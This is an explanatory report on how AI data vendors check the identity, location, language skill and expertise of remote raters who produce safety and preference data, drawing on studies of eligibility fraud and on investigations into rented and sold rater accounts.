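# Verifying the claimed expertise and language skills of remote safety-data contractors

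## Who supplies safety data, and what do they claim about themselves?

Companies that build AI models buy human judgments in bulk, paying people to choose the better of two answers, mark requests as dangerous or harmless, and find wording that makes a model misbehave. Most of these people work from home as independent contractors and never meet the company that uses their judgments. Their job titles include trainer, annotator, tasker and expert. Here, "rater" means any remote contractor who writes, labels or compares text for AI training or testing. A vendor is a company that recruits raters and sells their work, and a buyer is the AI developer or research group that pays for the data.

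Raters get this work based on what they say about themselves, for example that they practised nursing for ten years or grew up speaking Swahili. Vendors check these claims with identity documents, interviews, language tests and test questions hidden among the ordinary tasks. They publish very little about how many applicants pass, or how many of those should have failed. Most public knowledge comes from researchers' own studies, leaked documents and reporters' interviews with raters.

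### One question in Swahili

Suppose a developer finds that its chatbot handles health questions badly in Swahili. It employs no Swahili-speaking doctor, so it orders several thousand answer comparisons from a vendor, which recruits people to make them. In one comparison, a mother asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish child who weighs ten kilograms. Answer A is warm and idiomatic but tells her to give a 500 mg adult tablet. Answer B reads like a stiff translation but gives a dose of 100 to 150 mg. B is better because A's dose is more than three times what a child of that weight should get.

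The rater's choice is one record of preference data, meaning data on which of two or more model answers a person judged better. The developer uses thousands of such records to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the two scores r(A) and r(B) into a predicted chance that a rater picks A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

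If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters will split evenly between them. If A scores two points higher, it predicts that they will pick A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score well. The formula has no term for whether the rater was right. If a rater picks A for its good Swahili, training slightly raises the score of an answer that recommends an overdose in good Swahili.

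The same item could produce other kinds of data. If the rater marks answer A as dangerous medical advice, that mark is a safety label, a judgment that a prompt or answer is harmful or breaks a stated policy. If the vendor asks the rater to write new Swahili questions meant to get the chatbot to recommend an overdose, the work is red teaming, which means trying to make a model produce harmful output in order to find its weaknesses. To check quality, the vendor may mix in gold questions, which are tasks whose right answer it already knows. It may also send one item to several raters and measure their agreement, which is how often they give the same answer, usually corrected for matches expected by chance.

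*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked instruction guides for hundreds of contractors who review ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. The contractors read a real user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several generated replies. They must also escalate anything "with potential safety concerns". Language skill matters when summarising the prompt, because a rater who misreads it will rate every reply against the wrong request.

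Vendors deliver finished work to developers in batches. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York magazine that draws on interviews with more than 30 workers, describes the cycle using chemistry as an example. A developer finds its model weak in chemistry and pays a vendor to find chemists. They work until they have produced a batch, and the job stops while the developer checks how the data affects the model. The developer may then ask for something slightly different. If the new tasks take longer than the vendor's quote allowed for, the vendor cuts pay or rushes workers. The developer may also now want only organic chemists, in which case everyone else leaves the project, and a check of expertise that was good enough for the first batch can be too coarse for the second.

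Very little information about people moves along this chain. Managers refer to the buyer as "the client", projects run under codenames, and one agreement at Mercor, a large San Francisco vendor, allowed raters to describe their work only in general terms. Because of this secrecy, a rater who spent six months doing careful Swahili medical comparisons has no reference whom another vendor could call to confirm it. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that raters also cannot ask for what they are worth "as long as they can't prove what they've done".

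### From cheap labels to paid specialists

For years this trade mostly meant tagging images and text. The first chatbots also required people to write sample answers and grade the model's attempts, and companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI hired thousands of them. According to Dzieza, worry spread through the industry around early 2025 that this grading had produced models that sounded clever but were too unreliable to use. Software was the exception, because a computer can automatically test whether code works, but no such test exists for financial analysis or advertising copy. Developers therefore began paying professionals to write rubrics (detailed checklists of what a good answer contains), ideal answers to go with them, and "stumpers" (requests hard enough to make the current model fail).

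Mercor's three founders set it up in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies through AI-run interviews. They moved into data when developers kept asking them for professionals. In November 2025, Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* put the contractors' total pay at over $1.5 million a day. In August 2026, *The work of helping AI destroy work*, a New York Times report in The Star, put it at more than $4 million a day, shared among 30,000 contractors.

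The $4 million a day is the company's own figure, but it can be checked against financial documents seen by The Information, which Weinberg and Hornstein reported on in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. A Chinese summary of their article, 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI"数据工厂"* (2026), gives revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models, with roughly two-thirds of revenue going to contractors. June's revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year. Two-thirds of that is about $3.7 million a day, so the company's figure looks about right. Divided among 30,000 people, $4 million is about $133 each per day. At specialist rates that pays for an hour or two of work, which suggests that most of these people work part-time or spend much of their time waiting for tasks.

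Advertised rates run far apart. On 5 December 2026 the job board behind AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) listed 4,968 open roles, 96% of them remote, at a median of $50 an hour. Its companion page, *The AI Training Rate Card*, breaks the rates down by type of work and by vendor:

| Work | Who can apply | Advertised median per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming and AI safety | US residents | $90 overall; $50 at Mercor, $150 at AfterQuery |
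| Law, medicine and finance | US residents | $24 at Volga Partners, $300 at Surge AI |
| Medicine and nursing | All locations | $37 at Invisible, $180 at Handshake AI |
| Roles that ask for English | All locations | $12 at OpenTrain AI, $160 at Alignerr |

Some individual offers are higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertised $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the vendors as labour middlemen who supply credentialed professionals to the big developers at $150 an hour or more.

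Actual earnings can differ from these offers. Nearly every Mercor worker whom Dzieza interviewed said that demands rose and pay fell as a project went on. Low-paid work also persists, sometimes at the same companies that offer high rates. Mercor had about 5,000 people tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. In November 2025 it closed the project and invited them to a new one, which was the same job at $16. Futurism, reporting on a documentary about the industry, cites a study in which about 86% of data workers had struggled to pay their bills in the previous year, and nearly a quarter had relied on public assistance. The documentary features a woman with an Ivy League doctorate who was living on food stamps when she applied for a $55-an-hour Mercor role. People in that position, with or without a doctorate, have a strong reason to describe themselves as whatever the listing asks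 for.

Vendors use their workers' credentials as a selling point. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 "M.A.'s, Ph.D.'s, and college graduates", and Surge AI advertises Supreme Court litigators. A buyer cannot tell from a total like Scale's who compared a particular pair of answers, such as two answers about paracetamol.

### Five claims in one rater

The buyer of the Swahili comparisons is paying for an identifiable person who lives where the contract allows, reads Swahili well, knows medicine, and does the rating personally. Each is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

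Identity is probably the easiest claim to verify. A vendor can compare a passport photograph with a live picture of the applicant, or order a background check, as Mercor did for a writer called Katya (a pseudonym) in Dzieza's article. A clean result would not distinguish a paediatrician from someone with no medical experience.

Vendors care about location partly for reasons unrelated to quality. After Mercor cut pay to $16 an hour, a supervisor wrote that the company would not actively hire from states with a higher minimum wage. Only 18% of the roles on AITraining.jobs are open to applicants worldwide. An address in Mombasa makes it more likely that a contractor speaks fluent Swahili, but doesn't prove it. A Kenya-only location check would also reject a Tanzanian doctor who has moved to Toronto, even if she has the language and medical skills the buyer needs.

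Fluency doesn't show that a rater knows medicine. A rater who grew up in Dar es Salaam may understand every nuance of both answers and still prefer the one containing the overdose because its Swahili is better. Fluency also comes in degrees. Someone who chats easily with relatives may not notice that one word has made a written warning about liver damage unclear.

A contractor can also know the field but not the language. Swahili speakers count the hours from about dawn, so "saa mbili asubuhi", literally "hour two in the morning", means eight o'clock. A good doctor who relies on a literal translation could mark down a sensible dosing schedule. A genuine credential may also be only loosely related to the task. Nieman Lab reported that a recruiter for the vendor Outlier approached Carla McCanna, a new journalism graduate, about a "writing expert role". She had a master's degree but no experience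 of data work. Vendors also move people between different kinds of work. Katya came to Mercor through an advertisement for copywriting, and on her second project she evaluated chatbot conversations with people who seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam.

A vendor may try to check several of these claims in one interview. According to Contrary Research, Mercor applicants start with a 20-minute video interview in which an AI voice agent asks about their résumé and skills and assesses their reasoning, clarity and command of the field, with up to three retakes. This can be decent evidence about the person on camera, but it covers only those 20 minutes.

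The last claim, that raters do the work themselves, can be false even when their other claims are true. Dzieza interviewed a retail expert whose job was to write requests that would defeat a model. Her target time per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software, asked Copilot and ChatGPT to devise the request, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human. All the data vendors forbid this. Nothing in the account suggests that she lied about her name or profession, and checking either would not have caught her. A more organised version may exist in China. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the data industry there, reports unconfirmed talk of experts lending their names to machine-made data, which would attach real credentials to work the experts had not done.

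### Why safety data depends on the claims

Simple labelling requires much less trust in the rater. If a rater tags a photograph of a bus as a bicycle, anyone in the buyer's office can see the mistake. The buyer of the Swahili comparisons hired a rater because nobody in its office could judge which answer was better, so it cannot check a sample itself. It can pay a second Swahili-speaking doctor to review the first one's work, but it would then have to check the second doctor's claims too.

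Safety labels raise the same difficulty when harm depends on idiom, as when a message about a neighbour could be a joke or a threat. The problem may be worse in red teaming, because a failed Swahili attack could mean either that the model is robust or that the attacker's Swahili was too clumsy to test it, and the buyer sees the same harmless reply in both cases.

Buyers can check data indirectly by measuring its effect on the model. According to 虎嗅网, model makers now run ablations, training with and without a given set of data, and have blacklisted vendors whose data turned out to be a mess. This disciplines vendors, but it works best where a good test of the model already exists. Swahili often counts as a low-resource language, one with little digital text and few tests, tools or trained raters. To check Swahili medical data this way, someone would first have to write a test, and the buyer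 would have to trust that person's Swahili and medical knowledge too. Even with a sound test, a fault in one answer out of several hundred may barely change the average score, and a wrong dose for a small child could easily be such a fault.

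## How often are the claims false?

Psychologists and market researchers also pay strangers to do online tasks, and they often need a particular kind of person, such as a smoker over fifty. Like vendors, they start with little more than the applicant's word, but unlike most vendors, they have published the results of checking it. Much of this research was done on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace where people do short tasks for small payments.

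### Experiments on lying to get in

A good way to catch a lie is to ask the same question before and after pay depends on the answer. *MTurk Character Misrepresentation* (Sharpe Wessling, Huber and Netzer, 2017) did this with 1,108 MTurk workers in the United States. The first surveys asked about many things, including age, sex, upbringing, pets and sports equipment, and no answer earned anyone more money. Later, the researchers offered the same people new paid studies for one group only, such as kayak owners, and looked for changed answers. Some answers change innocently, because people make mistakes or have bought a kayak since the first survey, so the researchers measured this by also running most of the studies without restricting who could take part.

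| Entry rule | Workers who met it in the first surveys | Impostors among those paid | Changed answers with no rule | Ineligible workers who must have lied (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a dog or a cat | 70% | 24% | not tested | 74% |
| Owns a dog and a cat | 19% | 71% | not tested | 57% |
| Owns a kayak | 7% | 83% | 4% | 37% |
| Is female | 49% | 25% | 0% | 32% |
| Was raised Catholic | 30% | 39% | 4% | 27% |
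| Is 50 or older | 13% | 43% | 0% | 11% |

The test of the "female" rule gives the cleanest comparison, because the researchers randomly assigned people to a version with or without the rule and ran both at the same time. A quarter of the 141 people who got in with the rule reported a different sex than they had in the first survey, compared with none of the 154 who got in without it.

The last column is not from the paper, and it assumes that eligible and ineligible workers were equally likely to notice a study and that everyone eligible who noticed it took part. Sharpe Wessling and colleagues give much higher figures, from 49% to 89%, which they describe as the share of ineligible people who deceived. They divided the impostors' share of the paid group by the ineligible workers' share of the whole panel. This overstates lying, because honest people who don't qualify never join the paid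 group. Out of 100 panel members, 7 own a kayak and 93 don't. If 34 of the 93 lie, the study admits 41 people, of whom 34, or 83%, are impostors. Only a little over a third of the non-owners had to lie to produce that result, but dividing 83% by 93% gives 89%.

On this estimate, workers were about as willing to lie about owning a kayak as about being a woman. The kayak study still had more than three times the share of impostors, mostly because so few people own kayaks.

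How often people lie also seems to depend on what they are claiming. Sharpe Wessling and colleagues suggest that people lie more readily about possessions than about fixed traits such as age, because possessions are harder to disprove. If they are right, falsely claiming a medical licence should be riskier than falsely claiming to be fluent in Swahili, since many countries keep registers of doctors but none registers fluent speakers.

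### Hiding the rule and raising the pay

Researchers can try to hide the eligibility rule so that impostors don't know what to claim, but this works only in part. In four MTurk studies, Chandler and Paolacci (2017), in *Lie for a Dime*, found that a substantial number of people misrepresented themselves, both when the study stated its rule and when they could infer it from an earlier rejection or from similar studies. Others keep guessing. When Sharpe Wessling and colleagues needed regular customers of burger restaurants, 1,754 people passed their three screening questions, 149 of them after several attempts. Another 100 tried repeatedly and never found the right combination of answers. Workers also post tips on forums, for example that a study will take only people in a romantic relationship.

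Stating the eligibility requirement in a study's title makes it easy for people to lie about meeting it. The research company CloudResearch describes a study advertised "for men only" in which 44% of entrants had consistently reported their sex as female in the past.

Vendors can hardly avoid such titles, because doctors won't answer an advertisement that doesn't mention medicine. Sharpe Wessling and colleagues recommend asking people about themselves before offering any particular study, then inviting only those who fit. A vendor with a large pool could ask about languages and professions at sign-up, before it has a project to fill. Applicants would still guess that more skills bring more work, and some would claim every skill listed.

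Another remedy is to ask for proof. One of the three researchers wanted people who had written more than ten Yelp reviews, and almost 900 workers began the study. When asked for a screenshot of their reviews, all but 33 dropped out. The number who lied is unknown, because some of those who left may have been real reviewers who disliked the request or didn't want to make the effort, but a 96% dropout rate is unusual for such a request.

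Fernandez Lynch, Joffe and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Financial Incentives and Participant Deception About Study Eligibility*, tested whether higher pay leads to more lies. They offered 2,275 adults from a nationally representative US panel $5, $10 or $20 to complete a one-minute questionnaire about vaccines. After clicking the link, some learned that they qualified only if they had had a flu vaccine in the past six months, and others only if they had not. In a comparison group, where the flu vaccine made no difference to payment, 52.2% reported having had one.

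When people could earn $5 for reporting a recent flu vaccine, 63.1% reported one, compared with a baseline of 52.2%. The extra 10.9 points must have come from the 47.8% who hadn't had one, so about 23% of that group lied (10.9 ÷ 47.8). Across all six paid conditions, the estimated share who lied ranged from 10.5% to 22.8% and did not rise with the payment.

This is good evidence about small sums, but much weaker evidence about specialist work at $50 or $300 an hour, which can last for months. Higher pay may also attract many more unqualified people, even if each of them is no more likely to lie. The experiment could not detect this because it was open only to people the researchers had invited, whereas a well-paid job advertisement can spread to anyone. *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, a more recent paper, still cites this experiment on whether smaller payments would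 reduce deception.

Impostors varied in how they answered questions. In the study by Sharpe Wessling and colleagues, men posing as women liked pink phone cases, while actual women slightly preferred black ones. The men seem to have answered as they imagined women would. People who falsely claimed a Catholic upbringing were less likely than real Catholics to agree with the Pope, perhaps because they gave their own opinions. In the vaccine experiment, by contrast, groups with a reason to lie gave much the same opinions as groups without one. A buyer therefore can't rely on odd answers to identify impostors.

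### Why rare skills attract mostly false claims

The kayak result follows from simple arithmetic that also applies to Swahili-speaking doctors. Suppose 1% of the people who see a vendor's advertisement have the skills it asks for, and all of them apply. Suppose also that 5% of the rest apply and falsely claim those skills. Every 100 readers then produce one qualified applicant and 99 × 5% = 4.95 impostors. About 83% of the applicants are impostors, even though 95% of the unqualified readers were honest. The subtitle of *Lie for a Dime* describes this situation: "When Most Prescreening Responses Are Honest but Most Study Participants Are Impostors".

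In general, if p is the share of readers who qualify and f is the share of the others who falsely apply, then

share of applicants who are impostors = (1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

A 5% rate of lying is low compared with the rates found in the experiments. At 10.5%, the lowest estimate from the vaccine study, there would be more than ten false claimants for each true one.

Even an accurate screening test (one taken before paid work begins) can leave many impostors among the people hired. Suppose a test passes 90% of real Swahili-speaking doctors and only 10% of impostors. In the first example, it would admit about 55 impostors for every 100 real doctors, so 35% of the people hired would still be impostors. To reduce that share to about 5%, the test would have to reject 99% of impostors.

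The vendor can also change who sees the advertisement. If it writes only to members of a Tanzanian medical association, half of whom qualify, the same 5% rate of lying leaves fewer than 5% of applicants unqualified, even before testing. When a skill is rare, the choice of where to recruit may matter more than the test.

*Navigating the challenges of imposter participants in online qualitative research* describes an Australian study of children's health services that recruited through an open call. Nineteen people stayed interested and completed an online survey, but none appeared to be genuine, because their locations did not match the Australian states they claimed to live in. The researchers stopped recruiting that way.

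### Claims about skill

Software researchers have tested many people who say they can program, a claim closer to professional expertise than claims about kayaks or flu vaccines. *Software Engineering User Study Recruitment on Prolific (2022)* describes a search for people who could use Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside a web browser. The researchers surveyed 680 people on Prolific, a platform that supplies paid research participants. Of these, 206 described themselves as Node.js programmers, and the researchers confirmed 55 of them with a set of knowledge questions. The search cost £193, or about £3.50 for each confirmed programmer.

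So nearly three-quarters of the claims failed. *Do you really code?* (Danilova, Naiakshina and Horstmann, 2021) found that 42% of people who claimed programming skill on another platform, Clickworker, did not meet the study's criteria. These figures don't measure lying, because someone who took a short JavaScript course may honestly think it counts, and a real programmer can fail a badly chosen question. Whether a claim was a lie matters less to a buyer of safety data than to a researcher studying honesty, since a rater who sincerely overestimates their Swahili will misread the same warnings as one who lied about it.

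Identity checks do little to prevent false claims. Prolific requires a copy of each participant's passport, but *Are You a Real Software Engineer? (2024)* reports that people still gave misleading information to get into paid studies.

In more recent health surveys, the rate of false claims varied widely between pools of respondents. *Comparing Health Survey Data Cost and Quality* reports that 14.4% of 6,750 MTurk respondents said they had a made-up illness listed among real ones, compared with 0.5% of 4,134 respondents on KnowledgePanel, the representative panel that Fernandez Lynch and colleagues had also used. *Effects of Excluding Those Who Report Having “Syndomitis” or “Chekalism”*, named after two of the made-up illnesses, puts the MTurk figure at 25% of 6,832 people, all of whom had good records on at least 500 earlier tasks. The two papers seem to draw on largely the same respondents,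 so they shouldn't be treated as independent evidence. Respondents who ticked a made-up illness may also have been careless rather than dishonest.

Researchers disagree about what to conclude. Kay (2025) holds that data from MTurk "simply cannot be trusted". Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers*, discuss a study that lost 193 of its 529 MTurk respondents on eligibility alone, and they hold whoever designs the recruitment responsible. Either view is a reason not to apply an MTurk percentage directly to a data vendor, since the percentage may partly reflect problems with MTurk itself or how researchers used it.

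### Scale AI's expert programme

The best-documented case in the data trade concerns Scale AI's work for Google. In 2025 the business magazine Inc. published Sam Blum's investigation of that work, based on internal company documents. Landymore summarises the findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. A programme called "Bulba Experts" was meant to have authorities in relevant fields train Google's models. Between March 2023 and April 2024 it filled up with what the documents call spam, including "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

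One former contributor told Inc. that tasks often called for advanced degrees that many people working on them didn't have. A former queue manager, who reviewed and approved other people's work, said that clients asked for certain degrees but nobody verified them, and that there were no background checks. The manager recalled that the staffing team once sent over 800 "spammers", who flooded every task. Many got paid because there weren't enough reviewers to catch them, and some who were caught came back by disguising their location.

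In response, Scale told staff in memos and guidelines to refuse or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Banning contributors from Kenya would have suited the Swahili project poorly, since it would have excluded many Swahili-speaking doctors.

A Scale spokesperson said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed the company had "clear safeguards" for catching spam and removing it before customers received any work. The former workers had described how people were able to join, while Scale described what it did with their work afterwards, so both accounts could be true. The published material doesn't establish how much bad work reached Google.

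The figure of 800 spammers doesn't give a rate of false claims, because Landymore doesn't report the total number of people on the team. Eight hundred would be 80% of a team of 1,000 but only 1.6% of a team of 50,000. The word "spammer" also covers both a qualified chemist who pastes in chatbot text and someone who has never studied chemistry. If nobody asked for proof of a degree, some of the unqualified people may never have claimed to have one.

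### Raters working outside their field

Some raters are unqualified because they are given tasks outside their field. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported a change in the instructions for workers at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, who rate answers from Google's chatbot Gemini. Previously they could skip prompts that required expertise they lacked. For example, a rater with no scientific background could decline a specialised question about cardiology, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*. The new guidelines told raters not to skip prompts that needed specialist knowledge. Instead, they should "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" (quoted in Android Authority) and add a note that the subject was outside their field.

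Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that raters could still skip an item only if a lot of information was missing or if it contained harmful content that required special consent forms. One contractor objected that this limit would make ratings less accurate, because skipping had let a difficult prompt go to someone who knew the subject.

Google replied that its raters do many kinds of work and give feedback on more than the content of answers, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. This is partly right, since anyone who reads English well can judge whether an answer about heart rhythm is clearly organised. But in the paracetamol example, a rater who judged only the parts they understood could properly praise the fluent answer and leave the overdose for someone else to catch. The required note would help only if the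 people using the ratings separated out those that included it.

A perfect check on admission would not have prevented any of this, because the rater never claimed to know cardiology and the buyer gave the instruction. Giving people tasks that don't match their skills may also save money. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, on the sociologist Antonio Casilli's website, accuses Scale AI of deliberately assigning unsuitable tasks to justify low pay. It also cites a year-long investigation by the Kenyan outlet Africa Uncensored, which found that thousands of highly qualified "AI tutors" sat idle for months while others did the work for very little pay. If that is accurate, a vendor could truthfully advertise its experts' degrees and still deliver data that those experts had not worked on.

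### The missing number for today's specialists

None of this evidence shows the share of false claims among the doctors, lawyers and linguists whom vendors recruit now. It could be lower than on MTurk, because a specialist may have to appear on camera, sign a contract and keep up a pretence for weeks, while an MTurk worker who falsely claims to own a kayak has to pretend for only a few minutes. It could also be higher, because the pay is far better, the skills are rarer and a chatbot can now answer many of the questions that used to expose false claims. An applicant can also avoid the checks by buying an account that has already passed them.

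A vendor could estimate this fairly cheaply by checking a random sample of the raters it has already admitted. It would search a medical register for each rater who claims to be a doctor, and have a trusted Swahili speaker talk for twenty minutes with each rater who claims to speak the language. The sample would have to include people whose work had raised no suspicion, since an audit of flagged accounts would miss impostors who had avoided detection. With a sample of 200 raters, a finding that 10% were unqualified would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

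## Is the person doing the work the person who was checked?

A video-call audit tests whoever joins the call. If that person has rented the account to someone else, the vendor has reliably tested one person's Swahili but is receiving ratings from another. Vendors try to prevent this with identity checks, most of which come before the first paid task.

### From phone number to location

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an undercover investigation into the sale of rater accounts, describes the usual sign-up process. Applicants give a name, address and phone number and confirm the number through a link. They then supply an identity document, tax information and a way to receive payment.

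Confirming the phone number shows that someone involved in the application can receive messages on that phone. The country code is weak evidence of where that person lives. Neither shows who is filling in the form, since one person can hold the phone while another types.

An identity document gives the vendor a name, a date of birth and usually a nationality. It also makes it harder for a banned person to return under the same name. But an uploaded passport on its own shows only that the applicant has a picture of that passport, which the real owner may have lent or sold. A Spanish passport also doesn't prove that its owner lives in Spain.

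Comparing a live picture of the applicant with the photograph on the identity document makes borrowed documents harder to use. The vendor sets how close the match must be, and a stricter threshold rejects more lookalikes but also more genuine applicants. One vendor, TELUS Digital, asks for live video "selfies" during recruitment, according to its *Fraud prevention best practices when crowdsourcing AI data*. A match is good evidence that the document's owner was in front of the camera at that moment, but an owner who plans to rent out the account can pass the check with their own face and document.

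The same camera can help check that the person identified is the one with the claimed skills. Under Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers its Outlier platform, the company may use recordings of raters to measure their faces and check their skills. Meridial's *Privacy Policy* has similar terms. 虎嗅网 describes how Mercor interviewed Katya on camera first and ran a background check only after making an offer some weeks later. That order is safe if someone compares the face in the interview with the face on the document. Otherwise, a better-qualified friend could take the interview and the applicant could pass the background check. Public statistics on how often this happens in data work are hard to find.

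Tax and payment details show who officially receives the money, but not who ends up with it. Every detail in the vendor's file can be correct even when the account holder forwards a share of the pay to a hired worker. The file may still expose a larger operation, for example if the pay for dozens of accounts goes to one wallet. Asking for these details may also deter some people from lending their names, because the account holder could face a tax bill for someone else's work.

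Vendors check location using the IP address, which roughly indicates where an internet connection is. People can disguise their IP address, so an address in Spain is only weak evidence that the person is there. An address that doesn't match the claimed location is more informative, although travel can also cause a mismatch. TELUS Digital treats a sudden change of location as a possible sign that several people share an account, but a family sharing an account in one flat would cause no such change.

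### Checking again during the work

An applicant can pass all of these checks once and then give the account to someone else, so some vendors repeat them. The July 2024 version of Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023) provided for proof of identity only "in certain instances". By September 2025, Scale AI had reserved the right to collect selfies, videos and face measurements at sign-up and "at regular intervals thereafter".

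Raters' complaints suggest that the company uses this right. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI with regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* describes an invasive face check that raters must go through to earn money. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), summarising a Reuters report, says the complaints allege that the checks recurred without explanation. Rijo's *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026) reports that Scale called the claims unfounded and inaccurate and said that raters consent to its practices. No regulator had ruled when Rijo wrote. The complaints concern privacy law and don't show how many rented accounts the checks catch.

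Repeated face checks should work better against sold accounts than rented ones. Someone who bought an account from a stranger can't easily get the stranger to appear for a check, but someone who rents from a cousin next door can call the cousin over. If an account holder appears in time for 80% of checks, the chance of appearing for ten in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so ten checks would expose about 89% of such arrangements.

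Honest raters also fail checks because of poor light or a bad connection. If, for illustration, they fail 2% of the time, about 18% of them (1 − 0.98^10) will fail at least one of ten checks. A vendor that bans people after a single failure would therefore lose nearly a fifth of its honest raters, while a vendor that tolerates more failures would also let some rented accounts stay. TELUS Digital recommends periodic checks but gives no results from its own.

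Scale also monitors screens on some projects. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a company notice from August 2026 about software that captures a rater's screen about once a minute. Scale says the tool can't record through the webcam. The captures can therefore show what someone did on the computer, but not who was sitting at it.

Provectus built fraud-detection software for Appen, a vendor with more than a million contributors. The software checks for signs such as unusual speed, copying and pasting, and coordination between accounts. According to Provectus' marketing case study, *Ensuring AI Training Data Quality at Scale with Machine Learning*, the software raised the number of jobs monitored from about 50 a day to more than 1,000, and "scammer activity" fell by 25%.

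The 25% figure is hard to interpret because Provectus doesn't define scammer activity or give its starting level. Twenty times as much monitoring would normally uncover more fraud, so it matters whether the figure counts detected cases or estimates all of them. "Scammer activity" could cover both rented accounts and careless work by the right person, as could "spammer" in Scale's documents. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes leaked Scale spreadsheets that label some contractors as "cheating", which could also cover both.

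### Undercover among the account sellers

Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers began their AlgorithmWatch investigation with a Facebook post that promised more than $1,000 a week. It led them to a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members named after Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, though they saw no sign that the company was involved. The reporters joined as "Bartolome", with a Spanish phone number.

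Someone calling himself Felix, with a Kenyan number, wrote to Bartolome. He wanted to open an Outlier account in the name of a person in Spain, to use himself or possibly sell. He claimed to get ten such accounts a day ready for work. Felix disguised his location and began the application with Bartolome's number. Outlier's text message arrived on Bartolome's phone, followed by a request for photo ID. The reporters then broke off contact.

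The application had therefore reached the document check with Felix at the keyboard. The experiment doesn't show whether it would have gone further. But Bartolome had Spanish residency and a Spanish identity document, so he might well have passed both that check and a face match.

The reporters next tried to buy an account. "Rehan", who also had a Kenyan number, offered one for $70 and said it paid $35 an hour. Bartolome sent the money. Rehan then charged him $30 for an add-on and demanded another $50 before he would hand anything over. Bartolome refused and got nothing for his $100. Another member of a WhatsApp group invited him to join a credit card fraud against a Spanish hypermarket chain.

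Some sellers never deliver, so the number of adverts overstates the number of working accounts for sale. The same caution applies to Business Insider's wider count, quoted in Briefly's *AI training is booming*, of at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake rater accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters alerted it, and some of the remaining groups may consist largely of people like Rehan looking for people like Bartolome.

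In the second experiment, the AlgorithmWatch reporters posed as "Tudor", a Romanian account holder who would pay someone 40% of the earnings to do his Outlier work. Sanjib, from India, offered him access to an Indian account for $25 instead. Tudor also spoke to six people from Kenya, who all said they could get around Outlier's location blocks.

One of them, Victor, said he could do tasks in maths, chemistry and biology. He showed Tudor a Canadian account and said that he had used it the week before and that its owner let him keep 50%. Jonathan, a specialist in mathematical problems from Nairobi, sent dated images of projects from an Italian account. Mugo offered a team of workers but had no accounts for them. Outlier had blocked 40 of his for fraud, and he couldn't work out why.

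All of them were looking for business, so they had reason to exaggerate, and the reporters never watched them work. Mugo's complaint is more believable than the rest because it made him look less useful. If it is true, Outlier was catching at least some of these accounts. An American student in Germany who worked for Outlier also told the reporters that the company had started banning significantly more people.

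The reporters asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were doing the tasks. A spokesperson did not answer directly but said in a statement that every contributor "must pass identity verification before accessing work". The statement added that Outlier uses layered safeguards, including "real-time behavioral signals", and investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary. Victor's Canadian account could have met the verification requirement, since its owner would have passed the check before Victor logged in.

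### Why the trade pays

Outlier sets pay by what is customary in each country. AFP, reporting on research by Antonio Casilli, found that most data labellers live in low-wage countries, while pay is usually much higher in America and Europe. The same work can therefore earn very different amounts depending on the address on the account.

Suppose a European account pays $35 an hour, as Rehan claimed, and a Kenyan account pays $5 for the same work, which is an invented figure. On Tudor's terms the hired worker would receive $14 an hour, nearly three times the local rate, and the account holder would receive $21 for doing nothing. If H is the higher rate, L the lower rate and s the worker's share, the worker gains whenever

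s × H > L

In this example, any share above about 14% leaves the worker better off. If Rehan's $70 account had been real, it would have paid for itself after 70 ÷ (35 − 5) hours, or about two hours and twenty minutes. A ban a week later does little to deter such a buyer unless the vendor also withholds the week's pay. According to Popular AI, Scale's notice on screen monitoring allows it to withhold pay on some projects.

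Some workers have no legal account, so L is zero for them. In 2024 Remotasks shut down in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan and blocked new sign-ups in several other countries, including India and Vietnam, according to journalist Jon Gold's summary of a Rest of World report. A spokesperson attributed the shutdowns to "enhanced security protocols". AlgorithmWatch suggests that the closure may explain why so many of the people who contacted Tudor were Kenyan. They knew the work but could no longer get it under their own names. Excluding a country for security reasons can therefore create demand for accounts from other countries.

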